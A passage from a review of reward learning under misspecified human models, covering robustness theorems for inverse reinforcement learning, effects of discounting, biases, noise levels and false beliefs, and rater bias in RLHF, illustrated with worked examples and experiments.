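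Both bounds shrink steadily to zero as the learner's assumption approaches the truth, but they can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, the discount bound is 20. The real divergence would be far smaller, but a bound of 20 doesn't rule out a model that gives the person's typical action a probability of two in a billion.

### A gridworld and a landing game

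Hong and colleagues therefore also measured the error in a gridworld, where an agent crosses an 8 × 4 grid with walls and lava to reach a goal worth θ, whose true value was 3. The agent can also stop early at a waypoint worth 1, and 30% of its moves go in a direction it didn't choose. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often this happens and set out for the distant goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed that demonstrators had neither fault and tried 64 values of θ between 1 and 4. In all three layouts, small policy divergences came with small errors in θ, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The divergence also predicted the error in θ better than the size of the false belief did, because the same false belief changed behaviour more in one layout than in the others.

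The other test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown θ was the pad's horizontal position. The same pattern appeared when simulated pilots misjudged the strength of their engines or were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from 10 people and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The pilots tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. The learner at first assumed a near-perfect pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the policy trained on human flights. As they did so, the estimate of the pad's position improved, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a very large one in the reward.

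These results are encouraging, but the tasks were easy because the learner knew the whole reward function except for one number. The mixing experiment also moved the model straight towards the true policy, whereas a researcher improving a real human model doesn't know which direction that is. And the experiments confirm the pattern that log-concavity predicts, but they don't check whether log-concavity holds. Even so, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) is a little unfair to cite Hong and colleagues, alongside Skalse and Abate, simply as evidence that reward inference can be highly brittle.

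### When two reward functions count as close

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters. Multiplying every reward by 10 can make this distance huge without changing the person's preferences. The distance can also be tiny between people who want opposite things, such as one worker who values cake 0.001 more than fruit and another who values it 0.001 less.

In an earlier paper, Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared two reward functions by asking whether they have the same best policies and whether they rank all policies in the same order. They proved that the rankings match exactly when some combination of three changes turns one function into the other:

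- multiplying all rewards by a positive number
- *potential shaping*, the change that turned one story about the sluggish afternoon into the other, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any numbers Φ attached to the states
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same, which they call *S′-redistribution*

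Each question has only a yes or a no for an answer, so a trivial disagreement counts as much as a complete reversal. For the 2024 paper they used a graded measure, the *STARC distance*. Take all the reward functions that differ from R by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and let c(R) be the smallest of them, in the sense of having the least sum of squares. Divide c(R) by its length to get s(R), or leave it at zero if it is zero. Then

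d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It is 0.5 if one function prefers some policies to others and the other is indifferent between all of them. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, relative to the range of rewards at stake, when somebody optimises one function in place of the other. This is a good reason to use it, though the guarantee holds only for the dynamics and discount factor used to calculate the distance.

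With a distance in hand, Skalse and Abate can define robustness. With f again standing for the assumed human model and g for the true one, f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

for all reward functions R₁ and R₂ under consideration. In words, whenever the learner can explain the behaviour by R₁ and the truth is R₂, the two are within ε of each other. The definition adds that the learner must also be this accurate when its model is right, that the person must never do something the model treats as impossible, and that f and g must actually differ.

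### Errors that do no harm

The Boltzmann model passes this test for any error in the rationality coefficient β, even with ε = 0. A wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, and scale does not affect the STARC distance. Skalse and Abate show in their longer treatment that an error in β is also the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates if the learner needs the exact ranking of policies.

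A learner that needs only the best policy can tolerate much more error in its model of the person. With the Boltzmann model, it can learn that policy from anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best one most often. An office worker might choose the better dessert 51% of the time on Mondays and 99% on Fridays. No single β fits that pattern, but the learner would still find out which dessert to serve. A learner that uses the older assumption that people always choose the best option can tolerate no error.

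Whether the error is harmless depends on the measure, however. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* scores a policy by its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, so the scale of the reward matters. Under this score, the loss from a wrong β is at most proportional to the square of the relative error. That square is 0.01 if the person's true β is 10% above the assumed one, and 0.25 if it is 50% above.

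### An error of 0.01 in the discount factor

Suppose Mia and Otto choose between cake and fruit, and both get a reward of 0 from fruit. Mia gets 1 from cake and doesn't mind the sluggish afternoon that follows. Otto gets 951 from cake but loses 1,000 that afternoon. With a discount factor of 0.95, cake is worth 1 to Mia and 951 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 1 to Otto. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, both choose cake 73% of the time, so an observer couldn't distinguish their rewards by watching what they choose.

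If a machine plans Otto's lunches with a discount factor of 0.96, it calculates the value of cake as 951 − 0.96 × 1,000 = −9 and never serves him any. It still calculates a value of 1 for Mia. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor makes two people who behave identically seem to want opposite things.

Otto's rewards are Mia's after potential shaping, with Φ = 1,000 for the sluggish afternoon and 0 elsewhere. Adding γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes nothing for an agent with discount factor γ₁, because the increase on entering a state exactly cancels the discounted decrease on leaving it. Under a different factor γ₂, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves

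(γ₁ − γ₂) × Φ(s′) = (0.95 − 0.96) × 1,000 = −10

against a true reward of 1. A smaller error in the discount factor doesn't help, because Φ can be larger. If the factors differ by only 0.0001, a Φ of 100,000 leaves the same −10.

Skalse and Abate prove a general result about human models that potential shaping leaves unchanged, which include the perfect chooser and the Boltzmann model. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, such a model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The only condition on the environment is that actions sometimes affect what happens next. The number 0.5 arises much as the regret bound for an unknown planner does. Shaping in opposite directions can produce two rewards that lead to identical behaviour but are as far apart as possible under another discount factor. Because the behaviour is identical, the learner infers the same reward in both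 cases, and that reward must be at least half the maximum distance from one of the two.

Evaluating the inferred rewards with Mia's own discount factor doesn't avoid the problem. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.96 might conclude that she loses 959 by eating cake and gains 1,000 from a sluggish afternoon. These rewards fit her lunch choices perfectly, since −959 + 0.96 × 1,000 = 1. At her true factor of 0.95, the total is −9, so she appears to prefer fruit.

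The discount factor, γ, is hard to specify exactly. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, and that reinforcement learning researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

### A slippery floor

The same theorem holds for any error in the assumed dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid, where an agent that chooses to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they give the agent equal reason to choose right. If leftward moves get the opposite rewards, the two functions produce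 identical behaviour everywhere on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, where the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

The reward can still be distorted this way even if it depends only on the state and the chosen action, not on the next state. This restriction rules out S′-redistribution but still allows potential shaping. The shaping term includes the average Φ of the next state, which depends on the dynamics, so a wrong transition probability leaves a remainder, just as a wrong discount factor does.

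### Small changes in behaviour

Discounting and dynamics are particular assumptions, but a human model might be slightly wrong in any number of other ways. Skalse and Abate call g a *δ-perturbation* of f if the two models differ but never produce policies more than δ apart. They prove that f is ε-robust to all such perturbations (of a kind that never produces behaviour impossible under f) if and only if it is *ε/δ-separating*:

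d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies that f(R₁) and f(R₂) are more than δ apart

If two very different rewards led to nearly the same behaviour, a small error in the human model could make the learner mistake one for the other. A model is ε/δ-separating if rewards more than ε apart always lead to behaviour more than δ apart. It can be proved that no continuous human model has this property under the STARC distance, for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. The Boltzmann model is continuous, so no positive bound on the change in behaviour, however small, guarantees anything about the reward.

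The proof uses people who are almost indifferent. With β = 1, a worker who values cake 0.001 more than fruit chooses cake 50.025% of the time, and a worker who values it 0.001 less chooses it 49.975% of the time. The STARC distance between their reward functions is 1, because they have opposite preferences. It would take about 16 million lunches to distinguish either worker from someone who chooses by tossing a coin.

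This is much less alarming than the discount theorem. A machine that gets such a worker's preference backwards loses them 0.001 of reward per lunch, and the error counts as maximal only because the STARC distance removes the scale. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards so close to zero are unlikely. Requiring all reward functions to have a certain size would not exclude such cases, because potential shaping can make the rewards large while the worker stays almost indifferent. With γ = 0.95, this is true of a worker who gets 950.001 from cake and loses 1,000 in the afternoon. But if c(R), the function that remains after shaping and redistribution, can be neither too small nor too large, the Boltzmann model does separate different rewards, though the permitted δ may be very small.

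### Where the two theories part

| | Hong and colleagues' linear bound | Skalse and Abate's negative theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee under study | Small error on average over datasets | Small error for every possible true reward |
| Error in the human model | Average divergence over the states visited | Any difference in γ or the dynamics, or any small change in policy |
| Distance between rewards | Squared distance between parameters | STARC |
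| Unique reward assumed | Yes | No |
| Rewards allowed | Only sets on which strong log-concavity holds | All reward functions, for the theorems on γ and dynamics |

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a unique reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and for leaving strong log-concavity largely unexamined. The two assumptions are closely connected. Average the log-concavity inequality over the actions of a person with parameter θ. The gradient term averages to zero, which leaves

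KL(π(·|s; θ) ‖ π(·|s; θ′)) ≥ (c/2)‖θ − θ′‖²

Strong log-concavity guarantees that distant rewards lead to clearly different behaviour, which is the separating property with a different distance measure. Hong and colleagues assume this property, and Skalse and Abate show that it fails over a wide enough range of rewards.

Mia and Otto illustrate the disagreement. They behave identically but have very different rewards, so c would have to be zero, and the linear bound gives no guarantee for any set of rewards that includes them both. In Lunar Lander, the learner only had to decide where the pad was, and potential shaping cannot make one position look like another. Skalse and Abate's theorems do not apply to such a narrow set of rewards.

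Most practical uses of reward learning lie between these extremes, and a lot depends on whether the learner would ever consider someone like Otto plausible. If no single reward in the canteen can exceed 10, Φ can be at most 10, and an error of 0.01 in the discount factor shifts the value of cake by at most 0.1. The same error can cause a larger shift in long sequences, because small rewards at each step can add up to a large Φ. This is also why (1 − γ) appears twice in the denominators of the bounds by Hong and colleagues.

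Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their results. They describe a probabilistic version in which the true reward belongs to a set of likely rewards with probability 1 − δ, and the learner always picks from that set if anything in it fits. If the human model is ε-robust on that set, the inferred reward is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. It is hard to choose a set that excludes Otto without also excluding the real person. Somebody who would endure a miserable month for one event, such as the birth of a child, has rewards of very different sizes, and a learner that assumes all rewards are moderate would get them wrong.

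More varied data can partly serve the same purpose. On days when free coffee prevents the sluggishness, Mia still takes cake 73% of the time, but Otto, who now gets 951 with no penalty, takes it almost every time. This difference distinguishes the two, though the assumed discount factor may still be wrong.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also distinguishes the worst case from the average. It considers an agent that can't see the state directly and updates its beliefs from observations, using a slightly wrong model of how states produce them. The bound on the error in belief after any single observation has that observation's probability in its denominator, so a rare observation can mislead the agent badly. Averaging over all observations cancels the denominator, and the expected error is no larger than the total error in the observation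 model, weighted by each state's prior probability. Similarly, in the example of the person with the quirky dial, a rare action misleads the learner completely, while typical ones do little damage.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the most favourable recent result, for reward functions that are weighted sums of known features with bounded weights. Its learner chooses which environments to observe the person in. The result assumes that the person behaves in each environment exactly as the assumed model predicts for some reward close to their true one. Under that assumption, a policy based on the inferred reward loses, up to constant factors, no more than a sampling error plus the largest loss that the person's own mistakes cause in any of the environments. The sampling error shrinks with more demonstrations, but no number of demonstrations removes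 the loss from the person's mistakes.

Someone who is slightly confused about the goal, or a little more erratic than the learner thinks, can meet that condition, but a short-sighted person may not. A short-sighted worker and a patient one who get the same rewards value cake equally when there is coffee but differently when there isn't, so the learner would need one false reward for days with coffee and another for ordinary days.

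## When people choose less well, or differently, than assumed

Many people smoke every day while wishing they could quit. A learner that treats their behaviour as roughly rational can predict it well and still conclude that they want to keep smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to argue against treating human error as random noise. Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but the more often a person makes a systematic error, the more it looks like a preference.

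### Plans that people later abandon

With an ordinary discount factor, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people better. It multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the person is, so value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two are worth $3.44 and $3.23 today. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

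Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

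Such a person's behavior depends on whether they foresee their change of mind. A *naive* discounter expects to stick to the plan, so they buy the membership and then go home, while a *sophisticated* discounter predicts the change and never buys it. In the model that Evans and colleagues use, both discount rewards identically but predict their own later choices differently. The naive discounter assumes their future self will weigh outcomes by their delay from today. The sophisticated discounter resets the delay to zero at each future choice, as their future self will.

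A learner that assumes perfect choice and ordinary discounting must conclude that the naive person doesn't mind paying for a membership they won't use, and that exercise isn't worth the effort to them.

Skalse and Abate prove that when people don't discount in the ordinary way, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them, even if we know exactly how they discount. For example, imagine another naive discounter who enjoys buying memberships (worth 1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it. Like the first person, they see a value of 1 in buying and −1 in exercising once they have bought, so the two behave identically. Yet the first would gain 13 in total by buying and exercising, while the second does best by buying and not exercising. A helper who sees only their choices can't tell which one of them to encourage to exercise.

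### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer preferences and biases together. Their simulated person walks through a small grid of streets to get lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut chain. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a nearby doughnut shop can be tempting even if the café's total reward is higher.

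In one episode, the person takes the shortest route to the café, passes the second doughnut shop on the way and eats there. A rational doughnut lover has little reason to do this, since the other branch was closer to the start. The behavior fits a naive discounter, who sets out for the café and gives in when the doughnuts are near. A sophisticated discounter with similar tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

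The learner considers many combinations of five things: the value of each restaurant, the person's beliefs about which are open, the discount strength k, the amount of random noise in their choices, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or don't discount at all. It calculates the probability of the observed walk under each combination, then applies Bayes' rule. From the walk that ends in doughnuts, it infers that the person either chooses very noisily or is naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, since they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

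In the most telling case, the person eats doughnuts in two of three episodes and reaches the café in the other, by the long route. A learner that doesn't model hyperbolic discounting infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and this rises if the learner's prior makes high noise less likely.

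Nobody can look up the true preferences of an imaginary diner, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments:

- They showed 120 people the naive or the sophisticated walk, after two earlier episodes that suggested a liking for the café. The judges rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the naive walk and avoiding it for the sophisticated one.
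- They showed 31 people a version of the naive walk and 40 people a version of the sophisticated one, with no earlier episodes, and asked them to write their own explanations. These judges more often mentioned a false belief (such as not knowing that the nearer shop was open) or a simple preference for one shop than temptation. The model ranked temptation below those two as well.
- They showed 50 people the three episodes, and 54% inferred a preference for the café, close to the model's 0.59.

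The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The judges favoured temptation only when they already had evidence that the person liked the café. The reported margin of error on the 54% is 7 percentage points, so the range includes an even split, and the usual calculation for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a margin twice as wide. The result still counts against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one, since nearly everyone would then have said doughnuts.

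The model also needs the normative assumption that the undiscounted values are what the person wants and the discounting is a bias. Someone who thinks that a pleasure now really is worth more than a larger one later would instead count the discounting as part of what the person wants.

### Biases as changes to a planning formula

Hyperbolic discounting is only one of many known biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put several into a common form by starting from the *Bellman update*, a standard way to calculate a perfect plan:

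V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the current estimate of how much reward the person can collect from state s. For each action, the update adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of the next state, averages this sum over the states s′ the action might lead to, and then keeps the highest average. Repeating the update for every state brings the estimates to the true values. Changing one part of the formula produces a particular kind of irrational planner.

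| Part changed | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely, or less likely, than they are |
| Reward r | Loss aversion | Large rewards count less than proportionally, and losses can weigh more than gains |
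| Sum of present and future | Extremal bias | The peak reward matters instead of the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | γ is lower, or the planner looks only h steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | The near future suffers the steepest discount |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so nobody could check the learner's answer against it. They generated 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each, and gave the learner 64 possible reward functions. They scored it by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally assigned to the true reward function, where lower is better. A learner that ignores the evidence and treats all 64 as equally likely scores 4.16.

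### Why a known bias can help

When the learner knew exactly which bias the person had, every bias except loss aversion had some setting at which the person revealed more about the reward function than a perfect planner did. With 30-step demonstrations, a moderately optimistic person was the most informative.

A perfect planner often does the same thing under many different reward functions. Chan and colleagues prove this with a single choice between two options. Suppose that, for someone choosing in a canteen, cake is worth 1, 2 or 3 more than fruit. A perfect chooser takes cake every time in all three cases, so an observer can't use the record of choices to work out which value is right. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes cake 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so an observer with a long enough record can tell the cases apart, but only if they already know β.

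Their short-sighted agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid of ice with holes in it. Falling into a hole gives a reward of −10. Two goal squares give rewards between 0 and 4, and reaching a goal or a hole sends the agent back to where it started. The ice is slippery, so each move goes in the intended direction only 80% of the time. If the larger reward is 4, a perfect planner makes a detour around a hole to reach it, whether the smaller reward is 1 or 0. An agent that looks only five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward if it is 1, but not if it is 0. An observer can therefore learn more about the smaller reward from the short-sighted agent's route than from the perfect planner's.

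The same behaviour badly misleads a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann planner would be likely to head for the nearby goal only if that goal were worth nearly as much as the distant one, so the learner infers that the two rewards are similar. But an agent that looks at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the distant reward, and would walk the same way if that reward were four times as large.

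In the random environments, learners that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality often did worse than if they had ignored the demonstrations and kept their prior. Log loss makes this comparison harsh because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but a machine that acts on a confident mistake can also do a lot of damage. A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid such poor results. Learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality, as did learners that confused the two forms of short-sightedness in the table.

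Chan and colleagues found a similar benefit of short-sightedness in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into a lane between two slower ones. The learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would get by guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed, and the loss fell to 0.690. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That would help only if the robot had a precise model of their short-sightedness, which the learner was given in all these simulations.

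### How much noise to assume

Even if noise is the only problem, engineers still have to choose β. They often set it to 1, or use one value for every kind of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) argues for fitting β separately to each kind of feedback, because steering a robot through a task may be much harder than saying which of two movements is better.

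The learner can first estimate β in a calibration phase, where the person pursues a known reward function and the learner finds the β that best explains their feedback. It then uses that β to infer an unknown reward function from five new pieces of feedback. In simulated grid worlds, this worked much better than assuming β = 1 when people's feedback was very noisy, and nearly as well as knowing the true β.

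Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If someone picks an option worth 2 less to them than the best one, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−2β). That is 14% if the learner assumes β = 1, but less than 0.005% if it assumes β = 5, so at the higher value a single mistake can practically rule out the true reward function. Underestimating β is safer because, when the person chooses the best option, the true reward function remains among the most likely explanations whatever β the learner assumes.

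This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that an error in β is harmless, because the theorem assumes unlimited data from a person with a single β. In that case, the error changes only the scale of the reward. With five pieces of feedback, β also determines how much weight the learner gives them. Suppose the worker's true β is 0.1, and the observer thinks cake is worth either 1 more than fruit or 1 less. After three lunches with cake and two with fruit, an observer who knows β is 52% sure that the worker prefers cake. An observer who assumes β = 10 is 99.995% sure, although a fruit lover with β = 0.1 would choose cake at at least three of five lunches about 45% of the time. Given enough lunches, both observers would reach the right answer.

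Using one β for several kinds of feedback can cause an error that more data doesn't remove. Suppose a worker values a window seat at 1 and free coffee at 3. The learner estimates the value of the seat from comparisons, where the worker's β is 10, and the value of the coffee from demonstrations, where it is 0.1. If the learner assumes β = 1 for both, it estimates the seat at 10 and the coffee at 0.3. Each estimate is wrong only in scale, but because the scales differ, the learner wrongly ranks the seat above the coffee.

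The noise level also affects which questions are worth asking. Ghosal and colleagues found that a demonstration, which is a choice among all possible routes, reveals more than a choice between two routes when the person is reliable, but not when the person is very noisy. A noisy demonstrator will probably produce one of the many routes that reveal little, whereas the learner can pick a pair of routes for which either answer is useful.

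A fitted β can partly make up for biases unrelated to noise. It improved the results for simulated people who were short-sighted or cared only about peak rewards, though often much less than a correct model of the bias did. It didn't help with optimism, where the best β varied more from one reward function to another. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely, but about equally well under every reward function tested, so the close fit did little to identify the right one.

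Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, each of whom gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is small, and the method relies on people being able to pursue a goal that somebody else has given them. That is reasonable for coloured squares on a grid, but somebody's career choices would be harder to calibrate this way.

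### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model treats a person's errors as independent, whatever the value of β. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, yet the person takes A four days in a row. Most people would predict A for the fifth day, but a Boltzmann model given the person's preference for a short walk still confidently predicts B, because it treats the four earlier choices as independent errors.

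Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of separate choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π)

A person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but keeps whichever policy they have. The learner can therefore infer something about the policy from each action it observes, and use that to predict what the person will do next.

This affects inferences about what people want as well as predictions of what they will do. Suppose people who prefer route A take it 90% of the time, and people who prefer route B take A 10% of the time. If each day is an independent choice, four days of A are 9⁴ = 6,561 times as likely from someone who prefers A, and the learner is practically certain. If each person instead chooses a route once and sticks to it, the four days reflect a single choice, which may have been a mistake, and they are only 9 times as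 likely from someone who prefers A.

The researchers tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance. The new model adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes, yet did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen. The Boltzmann model failed partly because players stand still most of the time. It did better with those moments left out, but the other two models still beat it.

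Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the true reward function and left inferring an unknown one to future work. They argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behaviour either. That goes too far, since the Boltzmann model can still recover the best policy of anyone who takes the best action most often. But repeated errors can break this condition, as they do for the person who always takes route A.

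### Raters' biases in language-model training

Companies train language models partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Companies usually fit the reward model as if all raters were Boltzmann-rational with the same β.

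Some researchers give each rater a separate β to reflect expertise, but the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this still assigns a rater the same number in every context. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) replaces that constant with a function that the learner estimates together with the reward.

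Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one comparison to the next. One of their examples is a famous puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most people say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a bias of this kind, and a formula turns the estimate into β:

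β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

In the larger of their two tests, k was 30 and the threshold θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.2 then gets a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets a β of 0.002, so it hardly counts.

That test used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each case to a biased and an unbiased answer and simulated raters who chose the biased one three times out of four. They then trained a language model on those choices and measured how often it gave the unbiased answer.

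| Training | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| None of this training | 42.4% |
| Biased ratings, β = 1 | 1.8% |
| Biased ratings, β varied by response | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β did about as badly as 1. If three of four raters prefer the biased answer, the best-fitting reward for that answer is higher by about 1.1/β. Changing β changes the size of this difference but can't reverse it. With the two values of β calculated above, the best-fitting reward is instead higher for the unbiased answer, by about 5.6. Setting β by how likely the question was to provoke a bias didn't help either, because all the ratings of a question then got the same β. In the smaller test, that version produced 9.4% unbiased answers, compared with 54.6% when β depended on the response.

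The method depends on how accurately the judge identifies the more biased answer. It did so in 82% of pairs, after the researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it consistently picked the wrong one. Compared with training at β = 1, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but hardly changed for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. In the smaller test, which had only 21 questions, the improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

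No human raters took part, and every question had a known right answer. Most requests to a chatbot have no such answer, and it is much less clear which choices are biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but they defend it where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. Even then, the judge may mistake a want for an error. One of the biases in the smaller test is the sunk-cost fallacy, such as sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. Some people do this by mistake, but others do it because they really hate to waste a ticket.

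## When people believe or see something other than assumed

People who plan perfectly can still choose badly if they plan from false beliefs. Suppose somebody goes to café B 73% of the time and to café A the rest of the time. Café A is always open and is worth 1 to them. They think café B is open with probability p, and it is worth u(B) if open and 0 if closed. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives

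log (73/27) ≈ 1 = p × u(B) − 1

The record therefore fixes p × u(B) at 2, but neither p nor u(B) separately.

| Person's belief that B is open | Inferred value of B | Predicted share of B once the person knows it is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 99.9% |

Suppose a helper knows that B is open and could also take the person to a third café worth 3. The helper should choose the third café in the top row and B in the other two. An error in β would scale the values of both cafés by the same factor, but an error in p changes only the value of B, so it can change the ranking. If the person instead went to A 73% of the time, p × u(B) would be 0. This would mean either that B is worthless to them or that they are certain it is closed, in which case B could have any value.

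Human observers usually settle on one combination of belief and desire to explain a person's action, as did the friend who knew that Ben hates anchovies. Most reward learning methods instead assume that people's beliefs match the facts.

### An elf on slippery ground

Skalse and Abate's theorems on dynamics cover the worst effects such an assumption can have. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether false beliefs affect real people's feedback. They asked 211 people, most of them undergraduates, to review planned routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Some, chosen at random, read that the ground was stable and the edges safe, and the rest read that the ground was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. Nobody saw the elf follow a route, so nobody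 could learn from the outcome which description was true.

Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that interrupted the elf and made it replan. People who had read that the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the holes, by about one standard deviation. A little over half of this shift was associated with a change in how likely they thought the elf was to slip when the pictures showed grass, and about a third when they showed ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single five-point rating misses, or a wish to do what participants thought was expected of them, given the instructions.

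Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so an engineer probably can't avoid the problem by replacing comparisons with corrections. They didn't infer a reward function from the feedback, but a learner given the fact that the ground was stable would have to infer that the cautious participants liked long walks. Gong and Zhang had already shown in 2020 that a learner that ignores a person's false beliefs may infer the opposite of what that person wants.

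### Learning beliefs from known rewards

To separate p from u(B), an observer can watch the person in a task where the observer already knows the rewards. Suppose that on some mornings the cafés only hand out vouchers, worth 1 at A and 4 at B. If the person goes to B 73% of the time, then 4p − 1 = 1, so p is 0.5. The observer can then use this p to work out that B is worth 4 on ordinary days.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, developed this idea in 2018 for longer sequences of decisions. They look for the person's *internal dynamics*, meaning their beliefs about where actions lead. They assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational given those beliefs, and so values each action at

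Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

This is the sum from the Bellman update, with R for the reward and the person's own probabilities T in place of the true ones. In the training tasks R is known, so the learner adjusts T to make the observed actions as probable as possible. It then keeps T fixed and infers what the person wants in new tasks.

One training task isn't enough to infer what the person believes, because if they are walking to a known target, the learner can explain any step by supposing that they expected it to lead straight there. Tasks with different targets make this explanation much harder to sustain, since the same step can't lead straight to all of them. When the person's beliefs were not too far from the truth, assuming that the person mixed up the effects of the available actions also helped. This assumption rules out beliefs in impossible moves.

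In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL failed to learn the rewards of demonstrators with false beliefs. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than acting at random, but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first.

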